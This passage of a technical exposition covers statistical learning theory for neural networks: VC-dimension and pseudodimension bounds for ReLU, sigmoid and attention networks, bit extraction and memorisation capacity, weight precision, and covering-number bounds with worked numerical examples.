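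w₃ ReLU(w₁x) + w₄ ReLU(w₂x).

For a fixed input x, the signs of w₁x and w₂x determine which hidden units are active. If both are active, the output is w₁w₃x + w₂w₄x, and if only the first is, it is w₁w₃x. In each case the output is a degree-two polynomial in the weights.

Polynomials cannot change sign very often. One polynomial of degree q in a single variable has at most q zeros, so m of them cut the line into at most mq + 1 intervals. Hugh Warren proved a version for many variables in 1968. In a slightly improved form, m polynomials of degree at most q in k variables, with k ≤ m, have at most

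2 (2emq/k)^k

different patterns of positive and non-positive signs. For 1,000 polynomials of degree 2 in 10 variables, this is about 5 × 10³⁰, while 1,000 unrelated signs could form 10³⁰¹ patterns.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) apply the lemma once per layer in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and let Wᵢ be the total number of parameters in layers 1 to i.

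1. In the first layer, the input to each unit on each example is a polynomial of degree 1 in the W₁ weights of that layer. There are k₁n such polynomials, so Warren's lemma splits the weight space into at most 2(2enk₁/W₁)^W₁ regions. Within one region, every first-layer unit is either active or inactive on each example, whatever the exact weights.
2. Inside such a region, the inputs to the second layer are fixed polynomials of degree 2 in W₂ weights. Their signs split the region again, into at most 2(2en · 2k₂/W₂)^W₂ parts.
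3. Each further layer raises the degree by one and splits every region once more. At the last layer, the sign of the output is the label.

Multiplying the factors bounds the growth function by (4enL)^S, where S = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L. Since S ≤ LW, this bound is a polynomial in n of degree at most LW, so the VC dimension is O(WL log W).

The factor L appears because a weight in an early layer affects the polynomials of every later layer, so the count includes it again at each one. The factor does not appear for threshold networks because each unit's output is constant within a region, so the next layer's polynomials contain only that layer's own weights. Bartlett and colleagues call the average S/W the effective depth. It is close to L if most parameters lie near the input and close to 1 if they lie near the output.

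For the 98-100-1 ReLU network, the theorem with its explicit constants limits the VC dimension to about 265,000. If each weight has b bits, the VC dimension is also at most Wb, because the network can compute at most 2^(Wb) different functions and shattering d points takes at least 2^d. The bit-count limit is the smaller of the two for weights of up to 26 bits. It also covers rounded arithmetic, which the region count does not, because a rounded output is no longer a polynomial in the weights.

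With the growth function substituted in, the inequality from the first section requires about 505 million examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The finite-class bound for 32-bit weights requires about 44 million. Most of the difference comes from the exponent in the growth-function inequality, which is eight times smaller than Hoeffding's. The sharper VC theorem can't be compared numerically because its universal constant has no stated value.

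The bounds also apply to networks with real-valued outputs. For these networks, the usual substitute for VC dimension is the pseudodimension, the largest number of points at which functions in a class can lie above or below chosen levels in every combination. For networks of a fixed architecture, the pseudodimension equals the VC dimension.

### How close the upper and lower bounds are

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that when W, L and W/L are all sufficiently large, some ReLU network with at most W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at least a constant times WL log(W/L). Their proof uses bit extraction, explained in the next section, to store many labels in the digits of single weights.

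Their construction has explicit sizes, so one can compare the bounds for a particular network. One version has 10,001 parameters in 103 layers and shatters 441,540 points, or 44 per parameter. The upper bound for a network of that size is about 25 million. The two theorems give the same growth rate for the VC dimension, but in this case their bounds differ by a factor of more than 50.

The upper and lower bounds differ in order only because the upper bound has a factor of log W where the lower bound has log(W/L). If L is smaller than W^0.99, these logarithms are within a constant factor of each other, so the bounds have the same order. If L is proportional to W, an older upper bound of order W² by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum matches the lower bound. The order is unsettled only in the narrow range between these cases.

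For a fully connected network of width N, W is about N²L, so the ratio of the logarithms is about 1 + log L / (2 log N). This ratio is 1.25 for a width of 10,000 and 100 layers, and 2 for a width of 100 and 10,000 layers. Networks of ordinary shape are therefore hardly affected.

In October 2026 the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension was still open. According to Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, it remains when the width grows but the depth grows faster than any power of the width. If the width stays bounded, the order is known, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the VC dimension is at most of order WU, where U is the number of units. Nagler proves the best possible rate at which ReLU networks with bounded weights approximate smooth functions. Lowering the upper bound to match the lower one would show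 that unbounded weights cannot improve on this rate at any depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that bit extraction cannot raise the lower bound by more than a constant factor, so raising the lower bound to close the gap would need a new method.

### Transformers

Region counting also works for some networks with attention, the operation that sets how much each position in a sequence contributes to another. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study hard attention, where each position takes information only from the highest-scoring positions. The scores are polynomials in the weights, and the signs of their differences determine which positions score highest. For a sequence of length T, each attention head compares about T² pairs of positions for each of T queries, and these comparisons add polynomials to every layer. The bound depends on the logarithm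 of the number of polynomials, so the VC dimension is only of order LW log(TW).

The lower bound is of order LW log(TW/L), so some dependence on the sequence length T is unavoidable. The construction behind it stores a table of possible labellings in the input sequence, and each adjustable weight selects an entry. A longer sequence can hold a longer table, so each selection fixes more labels. The effect is small in practice. For a billion weights, increasing the sequence length from a thousand to a million raises log(TW) by a quarter.

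Most Transformers use softmax attention instead, which spreads the weight smoothly over all positions. Yang and colleagues exclude it because softmax can simulate a sigmoid, for which the known bounds are much worse. Region counting also works for message-passing graph networks, which a later section covers.

### Polynomial and sigmoid activations

The table gives the order of the known bounds. The lower bounds hold for the worst architecture of a given size, not for every one.

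| Activation | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL² + WL log W, or WU | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid | (WU)² | W² |

For an activation made of quadratic or cubic pieces, the layer-by-layer proof still works, but the degree of the polynomials multiplies at each layer instead of rising by one. After L layers the degree is exponential in L, so its logarithm is proportional to L, which adds the term WL² to the bound.

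An upper bound on VC dimension also limits what a network can represent. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply this to networks whose activation is a power of ReLU. They place a grid of points in D-dimensional input space and put a small smooth bump, upward or downward, at each point. A network that can approximate all such functions closely enough can give the grid points any labels, which means it shatters the grid. If the functions have s bounded derivatives, an accuracy of ε allows about ε^(−D/s) grid points. The VC dimension of a network with W parameters is at most of order W², so W must be at least about ε^(−D/(2s)), which grows exponentially with D.

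The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is not made of polynomial pieces, so Warren's lemma does not apply. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, replace it with a more general condition on the weight settings for which the outputs on some fixed inputs equal given constants. Apart from exceptional constants, these weight settings must form at most K connected pieces, with the same K for all inputs and constants. The VC dimension is then at most 2 log₂ K plus a term that is nearly proportional to W.

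For polynomials, an older theorem of John Milnor gives K, which leads to the bound of Goldberg and Jerrum. For the exponentials in a sigmoid, a theorem of Askold Khovanskii gives a much larger K, whose logarithm is of order (WU)². Since U can be nearly as large as W, the logarithm can reach order W⁴. For the 98-100-1 network the limit is about 10¹², almost four million times the limit for ReLU. Karpinski and Macintyre believed their method could give a smaller exponent.

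The sigmoid's disadvantage is partly real. Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* combines threshold units with linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. Networks of only linear units have a VC dimension proportional to W, and networks of only threshold units have at most order W log W, but networks with both can reach order W². One such network with 10,000 weights shatters 277,729 points. Sigmoid units can imitate both kinds, because a sigmoid with very large weights is almost a threshold and a sigmoid with very small weights is almost linear near a point where its slope is not zero. Some sigmoid networks therefore have a VC dimension of order W². The argument uses extreme weights, so it shows little about sigmoid networks whose weights stay moderate.

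### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

The functions sign(sin(ax)) have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension, because they shatter the first n of the points 1, 2, 4, 8, ... for every n. Let a = 2πθ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is written in binary. Multiplying θ by 2 moves its digits one place to the left, and adding whole turns does not change the sine. The sine at the i-th point is therefore positive if the i-th digit of θ is 0 and negative if it is 1. Adding a final digit 1 to θ ensures that the sine is never zero at these points.

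Suppose the points 1, 2, 4 and 8 should have the labels −1, +1, +1 and −1. The binary digits of θ are then 1, 0, 0, 1 and the final 1, so θ = 0.59375 and a is about 3.73. The sines of a, 2a, 4a and 8a have the required signs. Changing the first four digits gives any other labelling of these points.

The region count fails here even with one example. For a single nonzero input x, the function sin(ax) changes sign at infinitely many values of a, which divides the line of weights into infinitely many intervals. This cannot happen with ReLU, because it consists of finitely many polynomial pieces. For a fixed input, the output of a ReLU network is therefore also made of finitely many polynomial pieces in the weights, and each polynomial can change sign only a limited number of times along any line.

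The sine is not increasing, but Karpinski and Macintyre point out that some smooth increasing activations also give infinite VC dimension. *Lecture 15*, a set of course notes on neural network theory, describes an example shaped like a sigmoid, convex below zero, concave above it, and levelling off at 0 and 1. Such a function can contain tiny oscillations that large weights magnify.

The sine class has finite VC dimension if both the weight a and the inputs are bounded. If a lies between 0 and 1,000 and every input between 0 and 1, each input splits the range of a at no more than 318 points, where its label changes. The number of labellings therefore grows at most linearly with the number of inputs, and the VC dimension is at most 13.

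## How much capacity the precision of the weights adds

The class sign(sin(ax)) has infinite VC dimension because the sine extracts labels from the binary digits of a. A ReLU network can also store labels in the digits of a weight, but it needs extra layers to extract each digit. This technique, called bit extraction, lets a deep network fit more points than it has weights, provided some weights have many digits.

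### Reading labels out of one weight

Suppose a network must label the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 stands for −1. A single weight can store these labels as the digits after its binary point, w = 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875 in decimal. Given input j, the network then has to compute the j-th of these digits.

Vardi and colleagues read digits with the tent function of Matus Telgarsky,

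T(z) = ReLU(ReLU(2z) − ReLU(4z − 2)),

which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Applying T repeatedly, i times in all, gives a zigzag with 2^(i−1) teeth between 0 and 1. The i-th binary digit of a number is 1 exactly when the number lies on the falling side of a tooth.

To check whether the zigzag is falling, the network evaluates it at two points just to the right of w. If w has b digits, these points are w + 2^(−b−2) and w + 2^(−b−1). The zigzag has slope 2^i or −2^i, so multiplying the difference between the two values by 2^(b+2−i) gives 1 or −1. A final ReLU turns −1 into 0. For w = 0.6875 and b = 4, the two points are 0.703125 and 0.71875.

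| i | Zigzag at 0.703125 | Zigzag at 0.71875 | Difference × 2^(6−i) | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59375 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 0.875 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The network then picks out the digit for input j. At each step it adds ReLU(digit − |j − i|) to a running total. This term equals the digit when i = j and is 0 otherwise, so the final total is the label of j. For j = 3 it is 1, and for j = 2 it is 0. Two ReLU units can compute |j − i|.

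Replacing w with another four-digit number can give any other labelling of the four inputs. The network therefore shatters four points by changing one weight. This does not save any parameters, however, because the layers that read the digits have weights too. In a compact version, reading each digit takes two layers and 23 non-zero weights and biases.

A network can label more inputs than it has parameters when many stored weights share the same reading layers. Suppose each input is a pair (p, j), where p selects one of 1,000 stored weights and j selects one of its 1,000 digits. A hidden layer can select the weight using about three parameters per stored weight, or 3,000 in total, and the reading layers take another 23,000. With about 26,000 parameters, the network can label a million inputs in every possible way. Doubling both the number of stored weights and the number of digits in each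 would double the number of parameters and quadruple the number of inputs.

### Memorising any set of separated points

VC dimension only requires one set of points that the networks can label in every way. The pairs (p, j) are a convenient set, but real data doesn't usually have that form. Vardi and colleagues proved that about √N₀ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to memorise any N₀ points that lie in a bounded region and are separated by a minimum distance. The best previous result required on the order of N₀^(2/3) parameters.

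Their network has at most 12 units per layer and works in three stages:

1. It projects the points onto a line, in a direction that keeps them apart, and stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart.
2. It divides the points, in order, into about √(N₀ log N₀) groups. For each group it stores two long integers. One contains the rounded positions of the group's points, and the other contains their labels. Given an input, the network finds the input's group and loads the two integers.
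3. It extracts the stored positions one after another and compares each with the input. When a position matches, it extracts the corresponding label and outputs it.

The network has to store positions as well as labels because the points can lie anywhere. Halving the minimum distance makes each stored position about one bit longer, so the number of parameters grows only with the logarithm of the inverse distance. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network needs about N₀/2 parameters to shatter every set of N₀ points, so some condition on the points is unavoidable.

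A ReLU network with W parameters has a VC dimension of at most order W², so it needs at least about √N₀ parameters to fit every labelling of N₀ points. The construction uses about √(N₀ log N₀) parameters when the number of classes and the inverse distance grow no faster than a power of N₀. If the depth is limited to L layers, about N₀/L parameters are enough, which matches the WL log W bound up to logarithmic factors.

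### Bits as the limit on memorisation

The long integers in this construction have about √N₀ bits each, and Vardi and colleagues prove that this length is necessary. With fixed wiring, the VC dimension is at most Wb, so fitting every labelling of N₀ points requires Wb to be at least N₀. If the wiring can vary, the bound gains a term of order W log W.

Vardi and colleagues also show that shorter weights are enough if there are more of them. For any b up to √N₀, about N₀/b parameters with b bits each can memorise N₀ points, again up to logarithms. The proof divides the points into N₀/b² groups of b² points. A small network with about b parameters memorises each group and outputs 0 for all other points, and a chain of these small networks adds up their outputs. For a million points, ignoring logarithms, the trade-off looks like this:

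| Bits per weight | Parameters needed | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |

Up to 1,000 bits per weight, the total number of bits limits memorisation, and the number of parameters can vary by a factor of a thousand. Beyond that, the W² limit on the VC dimension means that more bits do not help. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) also measures a Transformer's size as the number of parameters times the bits per parameter.

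The VC dimension is therefore subject to two limits, Wb from counting bits and WL log W from counting regions, and the smaller one applies. Take W = 10,000 weights in L = 5 layers. Ignoring constants, WL log₂ W is about 664,000, which equals Wb at b = 66. Counting bits gives the smaller limit for any shorter weight, including all the standard formats of up to 64 bits:

| Bits per weight | Wb | WL log₂ W |
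|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80,000 | 664,000 |
| 32 | 320,000 | 664,000 |
| 64 | 640,000 | 664,000 |
| 128 | 1,280,000 | 664,000 |

The crossover exists because a network needs more layers to read more bits of each weight. A network with five layers can use only about L log₂ W = 66 bits of each weight, even if the weights are real numbers. With 50 layers and the same W, the crossover would be at about 660 bits.

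### Weights of one bit

At the other extreme, each weight is either −1 or +1. Mertens and Engel (1996), in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, studied a single threshold unit with such weights, along with two small networks. With W one-bit weights and no adjustable threshold, the upper bound of Wb on the VC dimension is W.

The unit reaches this limit if the inputs can contain zeros. If the i-th input has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the unit outputs the sign of its i-th weight, so each weight stores one label. The same unit with real weights also has VC dimension W, so reducing the weights from infinite precision to one bit makes no difference in the worst case.

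The result changes if the inputs also consist only of −1 and +1. Mertens and Engel searched exhaustively for the largest shattered sets and found VC dimensions of 3, 4, 7 and 7 for units with 3, 5, 7 and 9 weights. An exhaustive search for a unit with W weights takes on the order of 2^(W²) steps, so for larger units they constructed shattered sets by hand or with a partial search. They proved that the VC dimension is at least (W + 9)/2 for odd W from 17 upwards, and at least 24 for W = 31. The exact value for large W was unknown.

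Precision matters more for random inputs. With real weights, a threshold unit can produce half of all possible labellings of about 2W random inputs. With weights of −1 and +1, the number is about 0.83W, so for a unit with 1,000 weights it falls from about 2,000 inputs to about 830. Two-layer networks of one-bit weights come closer to the counting limit of W, reaching 0.92W when three hidden units take a majority vote and W when the network multiplies the outputs of its hidden units. The shattered sets that determine the VC dimension are rare, and Mertens and Engel warn that random sampling does not find them.

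### When nearby inputs must get the same label

Bit extraction produces functions that can change very quickly between training points. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies the effect of restricting this by requiring the network to give the correct label to each training point and to every input within a certain distance of it. The robustness ratio ρ is this distance divided by half the smallest gap between two points with different labels. At ρ = 0 the network only has to memorise the points, and at ρ = 1 the balls around the closest differently labelled points touch.

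For very small ρ, up to 1/(5N₀√D) with D input coordinates, robustness is almost free. About √N₀ parameters with √N₀ bits each are enough, as in ordinary memorisation. For larger ρ, up to 1/(5√D), the construction uses about N₀D^(1/4)√ρ parameters with 1/(D^(1/4)√ρ) bits each. In this range it misclassifies a fraction of each ball, which can be made as small as desired. For a million points with 256 input coordinates, and ignoring logarithms, the numbers are:

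| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 400,000 | 2.5 |

Each row again totals about a million bits. Vardi and colleagues' lower bound on bits shows that networks with these parameter counts could not use substantially shorter weights. So a more robust network in this range needs no more bits in total, but the construction spreads them over more weights.

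Kim and colleagues project the points into a low-dimensional space, divide it into a grid and number the cells. The network then memorises the label of each cell by bit extraction. It can handle all the points at once only if the ball around each point fits inside a cell. When the balls are larger, some cross the boundaries, so the network shifts the grid and handles the points in smaller groups, which need only weights with few bits. For ρ above 1/(5√D), the construction uses about N₀D²ρ⁴ parameters. The known upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters match only when ρ is at most 1/(5N₀√D).

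### How many bits trained networks store

These constructions choose the weights by hand, so they don't show whether gradient descent uses the digits in the same way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training language models on sequences of random tokens. A model can predict such data better than chance only by memorising the sequences, so the improvement measures how many bits it has stored. As the dataset grows, the number of stored bits levels off at the model's capacity.

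GPT-style models had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles the number of bits in each weight, but it raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The 32-bit models thus stored about an eighth of what their weights could hold in principle.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found a similar figure of 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small pretrained model on random sequences for 256,000 steps. After 16,000 steps the figure was 3.04. They also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights attached to a frozen model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those attached to feedforward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and those attached to attention layers stored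 2.03. How much training can store therefore depends on more than the number of parameters and their precision.

This evidence does not justify replacing b = 32 with 4 in the finite-class bound. The bound has to cover every network that training could return, and the measurements show only how much information about random data the weights stored during training. A smaller count would require actually encoding the trained network in fewer bits.

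### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Bit extraction also depends on exact arithmetic. In the four-label example, the evaluation points 0.703125 and 0.71875 need six and five binary digits. If the computer keeps only four digits and rounds down, both points become 0.6875, every difference is zero, and the network outputs 0 for all four inputs. Storing a weight to 1,000 digits doesn't help if the network computes with 32-bit numbers. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that real-valued weights can store an infinite amount of information, which makes networks that use them more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer.

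In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compare exact real arithmetic with a bit model, in which weights and inputs are fractions of limited length. Their main results are about how hard networks are to train. In a ReLU network, multiplying by a b-bit weight adds about b bits to a number, so the numbers stay manageable even in deep networks. An activation that squares its input doubles the number's length at every layer, so after 30 layers a 10-bit number has about 10 billion bits. In the bit model, deciding whether some weights reach a given training loss is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks. For polynomial activations, it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, which is believed to be much harder than solving NP-complete problems.

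They also show that precision can change the number of examples a learner needs. Their class consists of functions that multiply the input by an unknown weight c between 0 and 1. Inputs are drawn uniformly from 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^q, and the labels contain no noise. In exact arithmetic one example is enough, because dividing the label cx by x gives c.

Now suppose that the computer rounds each product down to q binary places. The label of the input 2^k then reveals only the first q + k digits of c. For q = 3, compare c = 0.6875 with c = 0.703125, whose binary digits are 0.101100 and 0.101101:

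| Input x | Rounded label for c = 0.6875 | Rounded label for c = 0.703125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 5.625 |

Only the largest input distinguishes the two weights. A learner that has not seen it has to guess, and the chance of missing it in n examples is (q/(q + 1))ⁿ. Doron-Arad and Mossel conclude that the learner needs at least q ln(1/(2δ)) examples to achieve an expected error below 1/(q + 1) with probability at least 1 − δ. For q = 32 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs at least 126 examples instead of one.

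With q + 1 equally likely inputs, a learner must get every input right to have an error below 1/(q + 1), which becomes harder as q grows. But for a fixed error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 46 examples are enough at any precision. The largest input seen determines the labels of all smaller ones, so a learner that has seen one of the largest tenth of the inputs can be wrong on less than a tenth of them.

The finite-class bound gives a number of examples that is enough for learning, which can be more than the number needed. It grows with the size of the class and gives no number for an infinite class, but this is compatible with the infinite class here needing one example and the finite one needing 126. The rounded class contains 2^(2q) functions, because the first 2q digits of c determine every label. With q = 32, δ = 0.01 and an error just below 1/33, the finite-class bound for a learner without training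 errors gives about 1,600 examples. In fact 150 are enough, since by then the learner has seen the largest input with probability 99 per cent.

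## Bounded weights: replacing an infinite set of networks by a finite one

Networks with real weights between −B and B form an infinite class, but a small change in the weights changes the output only a little. Rounding every weight to a fixed number of binary places therefore gives a network with similar output, and there are only finitely many such rounded networks. The finite-class bound applies to the rounded networks, and a separate calculation limits how much rounding can change the output of any other network.

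### How much rounding changes the output

*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) compares two ReLU networks with the same architecture whose weights differ by at most η. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, no layer is wider than N, and B is at least 1. The proof proceeds layer by layer.

1. A neuron adds up at most N incoming values, each multiplied by a weight of at most B, and a bias of at most B. Each layer therefore raises the largest possible value by a factor of at most (N+1)B, and after ℓ layers no value exceeds (N+1)^ℓ B^ℓ.
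2. In layer ℓ, the two networks apply slightly different weights to the incoming values. This adds a difference of at most (N+1)^ℓ B^(ℓ−1) η.
3. The incoming values already differ because of the earlier layers, and layer ℓ multiplies that difference by at most NB. The ReLU never increases a difference.

Adding up the contributions of all L layers gives a total difference of at most L(N+1)^L B^(L−1) η.

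Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, use this to build a cover. They round each weight towards zero to k binary places, which moves it by at most 2^(−k) and keeps it between −B and B. The output then changes by at most

L(N+1)^L B^(L−1) 2^(−k)

for every input. Once k is large enough to make this at most ε, the rounded networks are an ε-cover of the whole class.

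Some networks come close to the worst case that the factor (N+1)^L allows for. One example has five layers of width 100, no biases and all weights just below 1. If all 100 inputs are 1, its output is just under 100⁵, or ten billion. Rounding lowers every weight by almost 2^(−k), and the output falls by about 5 × 100⁵ × 2^(−k), which is 95 per cent of the bound. The cover has to include such networks even though nobody would use them.

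### A worked example

Let N = 100, L = 5, B = 1 and ε = 0.01. Then L(N+1)^L/ε is about 5.3 × 10¹², or 2^42.3, so 43 binary places are enough. The factor (N+1)^L contributes 33.3 to the exponent, 1/ε contributes 6.6, and L contributes 2.3. Making the cover ten times more accurate would add 3.3 places, while adding one more layer would add about seven. With B = 2, the factor B^(L−1) adds four places, for a total of 47.

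A weight takes slightly more bits to store than it has binary places, because the sign and any digits before the point must also be stored. A weight between −1 and 1 with 43 binary places has 2⁴⁴ + 1 possible values, so it takes about 44 bits. For B = 2, a weight takes about 49 bits.

With 100 inputs and one output, this architecture has 40,501 parameters. The list of rounded networks therefore has about 2^(44 × 40,501) entries, so the metric entropy of the class is at most 1.78 million bits.

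### Whether a shorter list would do

Ou and Bölcskei prove that no other list can be much shorter. When N and L are at least 60, the metric entropy is of order

N²L · log( (N+1)^L B^L / ε ).

N²L is roughly the largest possible number of weights, and the logarithm is roughly the number of bits each weight needs. The order is the same whether the distance between two networks is their largest or average difference over all inputs.

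The lower bound comes from constructing many networks that differ from one another. Half of the layers can produce any zigzag function of one input with about N²L corners, provided the heights of the corners are tiny. The other half magnify the result by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Each corner's height can then be set independently of the others, over a large range, in steps of about ε. Describing one height takes on the order of log(N^L B^L/ε) bits.

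The two bounds have the same order, but the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about one in 92 million in the lower bound, so the bounds can differ by a factor of nearly three billion. For a particular network, the direct count of 1.78 million bits is more informative than either bound.

The lower bound also limits compression. Ou and Bölcskei show that if weights restricted to a fixed set of values are to approximate every network in the class to within ε, each weight needs on the order of log((N+1)^L B^L/ε) bits. Evenly spaced values already achieve this, so a more elaborate choice of values can reduce the number of bits by only a constant factor. Much smaller networks could replace all networks of a given size only if their weights were exponentially larger.

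### Large weights and sparse networks

The metric entropy grows only logarithmically with the weight magnitude B. In the example, raising B from 1 to 1,000 increases the number of binary places from 43 to 83 and slightly more than doubles the entropy, whereas using 1,000 times as many weights would multiply it by at least 1,000. However, Nagler points out that some constructions for approximating smooth functions use weights that grow exponentially with the depth L, which multiplies the entropy by another factor of L.

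If only m weights are non-zero, m replaces N²L in the upper bound when m is smaller. Describing a network then also requires recording which weights are non-zero, but this takes few extra bits. Suppose pruning leaves 4,050 of the 40,501 parameters in the example. There are fewer than 2^19,300 ways to choose them, so recording their positions takes less than 5 bits per weight, compared with 44 for the value. The total is about 197,500 bits, a ninth of the original. In the lower bound for sparse networks, √(m/L) replaces N inside the logarithm when it is smaller, so the two bounds can differ by a logarithmic factor.

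### Weights that already have few bits

Networks with b-bit weights have two covers. One is the full list of such networks, which represents each one exactly. The other is the cover for real weights of the same magnitude, which also works for any subset of them. For fixed-point weights, Ou and Bölcskei prove that the smaller of the two gives the right order, so the metric entropy is of order

N²L · min( b, log((N+1)^L B^L/ε) ).

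For the example with 16-bit weights, the first term is 16 and the second is about 40, so the bit count determines the entropy. The full list has at most 2^648,016 networks, compared with 2^1,782,044 for real weights. Increasing ε to 0.5 does not change this, because the second term is still 34. The class would behave like one with real weights only if ε were too large for the cover to be useful.

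In shallow networks the other term can be smaller. With two layers of width 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is enough to round each weight to 21 binary places, which takes about 22 bits per weight. A cover of the 32-bit networks then needs only as many entries as there are 22-bit networks. The theorem assumes that the computer multiplies and adds the stored weights exactly.

Ou and colleagues find a similar threshold in how well such networks can approximate functions of one input that change no faster than the input. With very few bits, the error falls exponentially as b grows, because the smallest step in the output of an L-layer network shrinks like 2^(−Lb). After that it falls like 1/b, until b exceeds roughly L(log₂ N + log₂ L), about 45 bits for the example, and more precision does not help. They also show how to convert networks with high-precision weights into deeper ones that compute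 the same function with low-precision weights.

### Unbounded weights and the VC bound

Without a limit on the weights, no finite list covers the class in the largest-difference distance, even if outputs are clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. An example is the sequence of functions x, 4x, 16x, 64x and so on, all clipped at 1, for inputs between 0 and 1. At the point where the steeper of any two functions first reaches 1, the other is at most 1/4. Every pair therefore differs by at least 3/4 somewhere, so an accuracy better than 3/8 requires a separate representative for each function.

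However, these functions differ only on a small part of the interval. For example, 64x and 256x, both clipped, agree for every input above 1/64. A finite cover exists if the distance is instead the root-mean-square difference over the distribution of inputs. For clipped networks with unbounded weights, Ou and Bölcskei bound the metric entropy in this distance by order N²L² log(NL) · log(1/ε). Their proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, which the VC argument for ReLU networks bounds regardless of weight size.

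With bounded weights, the entropy is of order N²L² log(NB) + N²L log(1/ε). The second term is negligible unless ε is extremely small, below about 10⁻¹⁰ in the example. If B is also at most a power of N, the entropy is of order N²L² log N. The VC bound WL log W has nearly the same order, because W is about N²L. For the 40,501 parameters of the example, WL log₂ W is about 3.1 million, compared with an entropy of 1.78 million bits. The region-counting and rounding arguments both imply that a network can use at most about L log N bits of each weight.

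### From a cover to a number of examples

The sample bound for covers in the first section fixed the accuracy at 1/√n, but the accuracy can also be left free. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output, the same argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 2ε + √( (ln M(ε) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

for every network f in the class.

A coarse cover has fewer representatives but uses up more of the permitted gap. For the example with B = 1, a gap of at most 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires:

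| Accuracy of the cover | Bits per weight | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43 | 6.0 billion |
| 0.01 | 44 | 686 million |
| 0.001 | 47 | 286 million |
| 0.0002 | 49 | 280 million |

A fine cover is better here because each extra bit per weight adds only about 2 per cent to the metric entropy. For the same network, the finite-class bound requires 180 million examples with 32-bit weights and 90 million with 16-bit weights. So allowing any real weight between −1 and 1 requires about as many examples as storing each weight in 49 bits.

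This argument does not apply directly to error rates, which need margins (discussed in a later section). Bounding whole weight matrices instead of single weights, as in another section, can avoid the factor (N+1)^L.

### The optimal rate for regression

In regression, the labels are the values of an unknown function g plus random noise, and the aim is a small average squared distance between the trained network and g. Ou and Bölcskei adapt earlier work by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber to bound this distance. Suppose some network in the class is within ε of g, and training comes within ε² of the lowest possible training error. Then the expected squared distance is at most a constant times

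ε² + (ln M(ε²) + 1) / n.

The constant depends on the noise and the largest output. The bound divides the metric entropy by n without a square root, much as in the bound for networks that make no training errors. A network close to g makes almost the same errors as g on each example, so the difference between their training errors fluctuates little.

A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second. For functions of one input that change no faster than the input, Ou and Bölcskei keep the width constant and let the depth grow like n^(1/6). The best network is then within about n^(−1/3) of g, and the metric entropy is of order n^(1/3), so both terms are of order n^(−2/3), the best rate any method can achieve. An earlier bound based on VC dimension had an extra factor of (log n)⁶, which is about seven million for a million examples, using natural logarithms. Removing this factor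 required approximating g with weights no larger than 1, because the cover requires this bound.

In October 2026 Nagler extended the result to functions of D inputs with any degree of smoothness s, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. ReLU networks with weights of at most 1 reach a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+D)). This matches a lower bound that Charles Stone proved in 1982, with no extra logarithmic factors. Any combination of width and depth works, provided N²L² log N is of order n^(D/(2s+D)).

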